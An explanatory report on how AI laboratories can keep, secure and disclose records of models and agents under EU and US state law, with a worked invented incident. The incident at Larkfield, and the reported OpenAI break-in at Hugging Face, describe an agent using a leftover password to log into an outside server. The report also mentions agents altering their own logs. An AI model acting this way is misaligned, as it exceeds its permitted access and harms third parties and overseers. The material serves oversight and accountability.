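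Providers that control these logs must keep them for at least six months, though data protection law may require a different period, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for companies that use the systems. Most ordinary chatbots are not high-risk systems, so even after these rules take effect, they will not require a laboratory to log those chatbots' conversations.

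The duties on model providers matter more at present. Signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that provide models with systemic risk must keep detailed descriptions of each model, its evaluations and its safety measures. They must also record the main decisions in their risk assessments so that they can show the AI Office how they made those decisions.

| Source of the duty | What the company must keep | Minimum period | Applies from |
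|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice (signatories) | Documentation of models, evaluations and safety measures | 10 years after the model goes on the EU market | Now |
| Code of Practice (signatories) | Records of serious incidents | 5 years | Now |
| Digital Services Act | Documents supporting risk assessments | 3 years | Now, for designated services with duties in force |
| California, SB 53 | Passages removed from published safety documents | 5 years | 1 January 2026 |
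| New York, RAISE Act | Passages removed from published safety documents | 5 years | 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation of high-risk systems | 10 years | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | 6 months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the published versions but must keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not require them to keep the test results or staff discussions behind those documents. New York's law was stricter at first. The New York State Senate's original text required developers to keep their safety protocol, with the date of every revision,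 for as long as the model was in use plus five years. In March 2026, lawmakers replaced that rule with one that matches California's.

Both state laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 calculations would therefore count as a systemic-risk model in the EU but not as a frontier model in California or New York.

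Even for the largest models, the states' definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It mostly requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape its controls also qualifies, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's law did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this a mistake.

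When an incident qualifies, the company needs to be able to prove when it found out. California allows 15 days from discovery to report it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Both states allow only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. An incident file should therefore record separately when the first alert came and when staff understood what it meant.

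### Reconstructing one action

No law in the table lists the data needed to explain a single action by an AI agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, offers a starting point. It sorts the causes of incidents into three groups: the system itself, such as its training data; the context, such as a malicious instruction hidden on a web page; and the agent's "cognitive" errors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used. According to the paper, public incident reports usually lack the most useful evidence, including the agent's reasoning and browsing history.

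In practice, a laboratory would need to store the following for each action:

| Item | What to store | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and time | A unique number for the action, the task it belonged to, the account code and the time | To put events in order and find related ones |
| Model | The version name and a hash of the weights | To test the right model |
| System prompt | The version number, linked to the full text | To see what the company told the model to do |
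| Input | Everything the model received, including earlier messages, files and web pages | To find a hidden instruction or a missing fact |
| Output | The answer in full, and any reasoning the model wrote before it | To see what it produced and how it described the task |
| Sampling settings | The degree of randomness, the random seed and length limits | To rerun the model under the same conditions |
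| Tool calls | Each command, the password or permission used, and the result | To establish what happened outside the model |
| Safety filters | The filter's version, its score, the threshold and the decision | To tell whether a filter missed the action or was off |
| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and what they could see | To tell whether a person made an informed choice |

The last item is easy to record badly. If the log contains only "approved", nobody can tell whether the employee saw the full command or the agent's one-line summary of it.

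Investigators should treat the reasoning text as a clue and check it against the tool calls. It may show that an agent mistook a real company's server for part of a test, but it does not always include what determined the agent's behaviour.

The software that records an agent's actions should run outside the agent's reach, because an agent that can obtain passwords or change files might alter its own log, intentionally or not. For the same reason, the engineers who run a product should not be able to edit its records.

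### Why rerunning the model is not enough

A company that stores only the input and settings can rarely regenerate the same output on request, because the results can vary even with the usual randomness in word choice switched off.

The remaining variation comes largely from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, so subtracting 1,000 gives 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 0 + 4 = 4. Graphics chips process many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which they add numbers. This can reverse the ranking of two words with nearly equal scores, so the model picks a different word and continues the answer from there.

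*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, reports that an open-weight model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question 1,000 times with randomness off. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. A laboratory could use that method for its riskiest tests, but it would still not recreate the conditions the agent acted in, because websites change, passwords expire and the company whose server the agent entered will have locked it out.

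The log therefore has to record the output word for word. Rerunning the model can help show how often it behaves that way, but not what it wrote on a particular occasion. Investigators can also give the model the recorded input and output and calculate how probable it found each recorded word. If the log attributes a long passage to a model that would almost never produce it, either the version number is wrong or someone has changed the text.

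### A log that reveals changes

A company that edits its own log may leave no visible trace. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses the same kind of short code that can identify a file of model weights, and works as follows:

1. The logging software gives the new entry a number and a time.
2. It looks up the hash of the previous entry. The first entry uses a fixed starting value.
3. It calculates a new hash from the number, the time, the content and the previous hash together.
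4. It stores the entry with both hashes in a place where software can add entries but not edit them.

The hash of each log entry is hᵢ = H(i, tᵢ, cᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), where H is the hash function, i the entry's number, tᵢ its time, cᵢ its content and hᵢ₋₁ the hash of the previous entry. Anyone can check the log by repeating the calculation from the first entry.

To see the effect in a simplified example, suppose three entries record that an agent copied 12, then 40, then 7 files. The hash function multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the number of files, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The starting hash is 5, and the example leaves out the entry number and time.

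| Entry | Files copied | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 | 50 + 12 = 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 40 | 62 | 620 + 40 = 660, remainder 78 | 78 |
| 3 | 7 | 78 | 780 + 7 = 787, remainder 11 | 11 |

An employee later changes "40 files" to "4 files" in the second entry. The check now gives 624, with a remainder of 42, which does not match the stored 78. If the employee replaces 78 with 42, the third entry's hash becomes 39, which does not match the stored 11. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible results, so nobody can realistically find a false entry with the same hash.

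The employee could, however, also recalculate every later hash, leaving a chain that is consistent but false. The only protection is a copy of a recent hash outside the company's control. If an auditor holds the original hash, 11, the new value of 39 reveals the change. In 1995 Surety, a company founded by the inventors of the technique, began printing a hash in the small ads of *The New York Times*, where nobody could quietly replace it. A laboratory could send its latest hash to an outside timestamping service every hour. Someone could still rewrite or delete the entries made since the last deposit, so more frequent deposits leave fewer entries exposed.

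A hash chain shows that an entry changed, but not who changed it. It does not detect entries that were false when made or events that the software never logged.

A user may have the right to have a conversation erased, and erasing it would break the chain if the chain contained the conversation itself. The laboratory can store conversations elsewhere and put only their hashes in the chain, adding a secret random value to each conversation before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short prompt, hash it and see whether it matched. When the laboratory erases the conversation and its random value, the chain remains intact and reveals nothing about the text. An investigator can also check one conversation against the chain without seeing any others.

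### What storage costs

Suppose a laboratory handles a billion requests a day, and each adds 10 kilobytes of new text (roughly 1,700 words) and one kilobyte of other data. The logs would grow by 11 terabytes a day, or 2.75 if they compress to a quarter of their size. Six months of compressed logs would take up about 500 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a common order of magnitude for cloud storage, storing them would cost about $10,000 a month.

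If one request in a hundred includes a one-megabyte image, images add 10 terabytes a day that barely compress. Six months of records would then take up about 2,300 terabytes and cost about $47,000 a month to store, or about $140,000 with three copies, which is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue.

A carelessly designed log of an AI agent's work can take up far more storage than it needs. An agent rereads its whole history at every step, so a log that stores the full input each time saves the same text repeatedly. If each of 200 steps adds five kilobytes, the new text totals one megabyte, but the log grows to about 100 megabytes. Storing each piece of text once and referring back to it avoids this without losing evidence.

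Keeping everything is a bigger problem for users than for the company's budget. A large archive of conversations attracts thieves, police and opponents in lawsuits, and the GDPR limits how long a company may keep it. Companies therefore have a strong privacy reason to delete logs but only a weak financial one.

### How long to keep what

Because that reason applies mainly to records about users, the retention period should depend on what a record contains. System prompts, filter settings, evaluation results and risk assessments contain little personal data. A laboratory can keep every version for ten years after the model goes on the market, which also satisfies the Code of Practice. It can keep released weights for the same period. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which would cost about $40 a month to store. The copies need strong protection against theft.

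A company should keep logs of its own agents, including those in safety tests, for at least a year, because outsiders may discover a break-in months later. It should keep incident files for five years. Users' conversations should normally have the shortest retention period, perhaps 30 days, but the company should keep those flagged by safety filters for longer. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, similarly advises companies with high-risk systems to log what the law's purposes require and no more, and to replace names with codes where possible.

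A shorter retention period is safe only if the company can suspend deletion. Each stored record can carry a list of the legal holds that apply to it, and the deletion program removes a record only when its retention period has ended and the list is empty. Staff should be able to select records by account, date, model version or incident number. Because finding the relevant records takes time, the company should first stop all deletion in the affected database for a day or two, then release the irrelevant records. It needs to test this process with invented cases, including staff chats, to confirm that it can separate one group of records from another before a judge requires it.

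An access log records who searched, opened or exported the stored data, and it can have its own hash chain. It protects users from employees who might look through their data out of curiosity. It can also show whether anyone, including a manager, opened a damaging report before a certain date.

From the first hour of an incident, the company should keep legal advice separate from engineering facts. Engineers should write a dated account of what happened, what they checked and what they do not yet know, without opinions on liability, and lawyers should put their advice in a separate file. Courts may order a company to disclose an ordinary incident report even if its lawyers commissioned it, so any legal advice in the report could be disclosed too.

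An index lets a company answer a narrow request without handing over unrelated records. Staff should be able to search it by date, model version, type of tool call, filter decision, country and incident number without reading the conversations. Without an index, a company asked for one model's connections to outside computers in July has to hand over far too much or argue that it cannot find the records. The company should save each search with its exact terms and number of results, so that an official can check what it left out. New York will require large developers to name three contacts and make the first responsible for receiving inquiries from authorities. That person needs to know where every category of record is.

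### An invented incident

Suppose Larkfield, a fictional laboratory that has signed the Code of Practice, tests a coding agent on 3 February 2027. At 14:07 on Tuesday 2 March, a web-hosting company emails Larkfield to complain that one of the laboratory's computers logged into one of the company's servers a month earlier.

The engineer on duty opens an incident file at 14:20 and notes both times. She places a hold on all records of that model since 1 February and on the test team's chat channel. The channel deletes messages after 30 days, so those from 3 February would have been deleted in three days.

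By 15:30 she has searched the index for the hosting company's address and found three logins in one test run. The tool calls show that the agent had found a password in a file a contractor had left behind. The safety filter had scored the login command's risk at 0.62 and allowed it because the threshold was 0.80. In its reasoning, the agent described the server as part of the exercise. A change record shows that someone had opened the test network to the internet on 2 February. Under the classification in the 2025 paper, the open network is a system cause, the password is a contextual cause, and the agent's mistaken belief about the server is a cognitive cause. Larkfield can correct each separately.

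The next day, staff recalculate the hash chain and find that it matches the codes held by an outside timestamping service. They run the model 200 times from the same starting point on an isolated copy of the network, and it tries to log in during nine of those runs, or 4.5%. The behaviour was therefore not a one-off, and a test of ten runs would have missed it about 63% of the time.

Nobody was hurt, so Larkfield owes no report to California or New York. Under the Code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. Larkfield decides that the incident probably counts and reports to the AI Office on 6 March. Its outside lawyers write a separate memo about possible claims by the hosting company.

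On 18 March the AI Office sends a formal request for records of every connection the model made outside the test network between 1 February and 2 March, the system prompts and filter settings in force, and the date on which staff first knew the network was open. The index returns 46 connections, 43 of them routine software downloads. Larkfield sends the records of all 46, with the search terms and the relevant part of the hash chain. It withholds the lawyers' memo and does not have to send records of a month of unrelated tests.

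The last question is harder. On 3 February an engineer wrote in the team chat, "Should the sandbox be able to see the internet?", and nobody replied. Larkfield has to answer that an employee noticed the open network on the day of the break-in. Without the hold, it would have lost the message and might have answered, honestly but wrongly, that nobody knew until March.

### The incentive to write less down

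That message could help the AI Office argue that Larkfield was negligent. A cautious manager might conclude that engineers should ask such questions aloud instead of in writing, or run fewer tests. This has some logic, because a company that never tests for a danger has no findings that contradict its advertising and fewer warnings that its managers could ignore.

There is some evidence that companies respond to damaging leaks by restricting internal research. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that company lawyers had screened, and sometimes blocked, research on children's safety in virtual reality. They said this began after an employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies in 2021. Meta denied suppressing research. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence addresses part of this problem by generally barring plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement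 to prove negligence. But several courts have refused to extend that protection to the internal analysis that led to the improvement.

The first reason to keep candid records is that other people have records too. The hosting company has its own logs, as Hugging Face did when it detected OpenAI's agents. If Larkfield had no logs of its own, it could not show that the agent had logged in three times rather than 300, or that 43 of its 46 connections were harmless. Investigators and the press would be free to assume the worst. Records can also help the company directly, for example by proving that a filter was in place or that a manager acted within an hour of a warning.

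Records are also necessary for safety. Without its logs, Larkfield could not have found the stray password, the open network or the filter's threshold, and the same agent might have broken into a hospital the following month.

Jurisdictions differ in how strongly they discourage companies from writing nothing down. In the EU, a missing risk assessment can itself be the breach, so writing nothing protects a company very little. SB 53 also penalises a company that does not publish the required documents or follow its own framework, but the maximum is $1 million per violation, and the company decides what its framework promises, so it can promise fewer tests. American courts punish a company for losing evidence it should have kept, but not for failing to create a record that no law required.

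Companies have a real incentive to write less, particularly in the United States, but doing so is usually a mistake. It protects a company from its own documents only if the danger never materialises or nobody outside notices. Companies can reduce the temptation by automating logs, version histories and test results, so that no employee has to decide whether to create an awkward record. Software cannot produce the analysis, such as an engineer's opinion that a test was reckless, and employees can easily be too afraid to write it down.

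### Protected reporting

Since 1976, aviation has dealt with the same fear by letting American pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. NASA has collected about two million reports. The Federal Aviation Administration does not use them in enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime, and it generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation that the pilot reported within ten days. A 2005 law similarly protects American hospitals' analyses of medical errors from disclosure in lawsuits, but it does not protect patients' original records.

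The rule for hospitals is the better model for AI laboratories. It would keep an engineer's candid analysis or account of a near miss out of penalty proceedings, but investigators could still demand the logs, system prompts and access records. Without that access, a company could make any damaging fact unusable by putting it in a protected report. The protection should end where there is evidence of deliberate wrongdoing or a false report.

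Existing AI laws offer much less protection. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but California's attorney general can still use them against the company. A company that expects each report to lead to a penalty will report the minimum, which weakens a law that, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy.

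SB 53 gives more protection to employees who report dangers than to companies that are candid. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and must send them monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

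The weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is their limited coverage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility, and the final text protects only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer at Larkfield who asked about the network might not qualify. The law's list of recipients for protected disclosures also omits outside evaluators, with whom OpenAI's three dismissed safety employees allegedly shared confidential information. California's general whistleblower law may still help some people SB 53 leaves out.

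Independent testing would also reduce the problem, because the company would no longer decide alone which findings to write down. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that large developers in Illinois must undergo annual outside audits from January 2028 and give the full report to the state's attorney general on request. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement of recommendations that are not yet law, proposes independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, along with wider incident reporting. An auditor can still examine only the logs that the laboratory kept, so either measure would work much better if the law set a minimum for what those logs contain.
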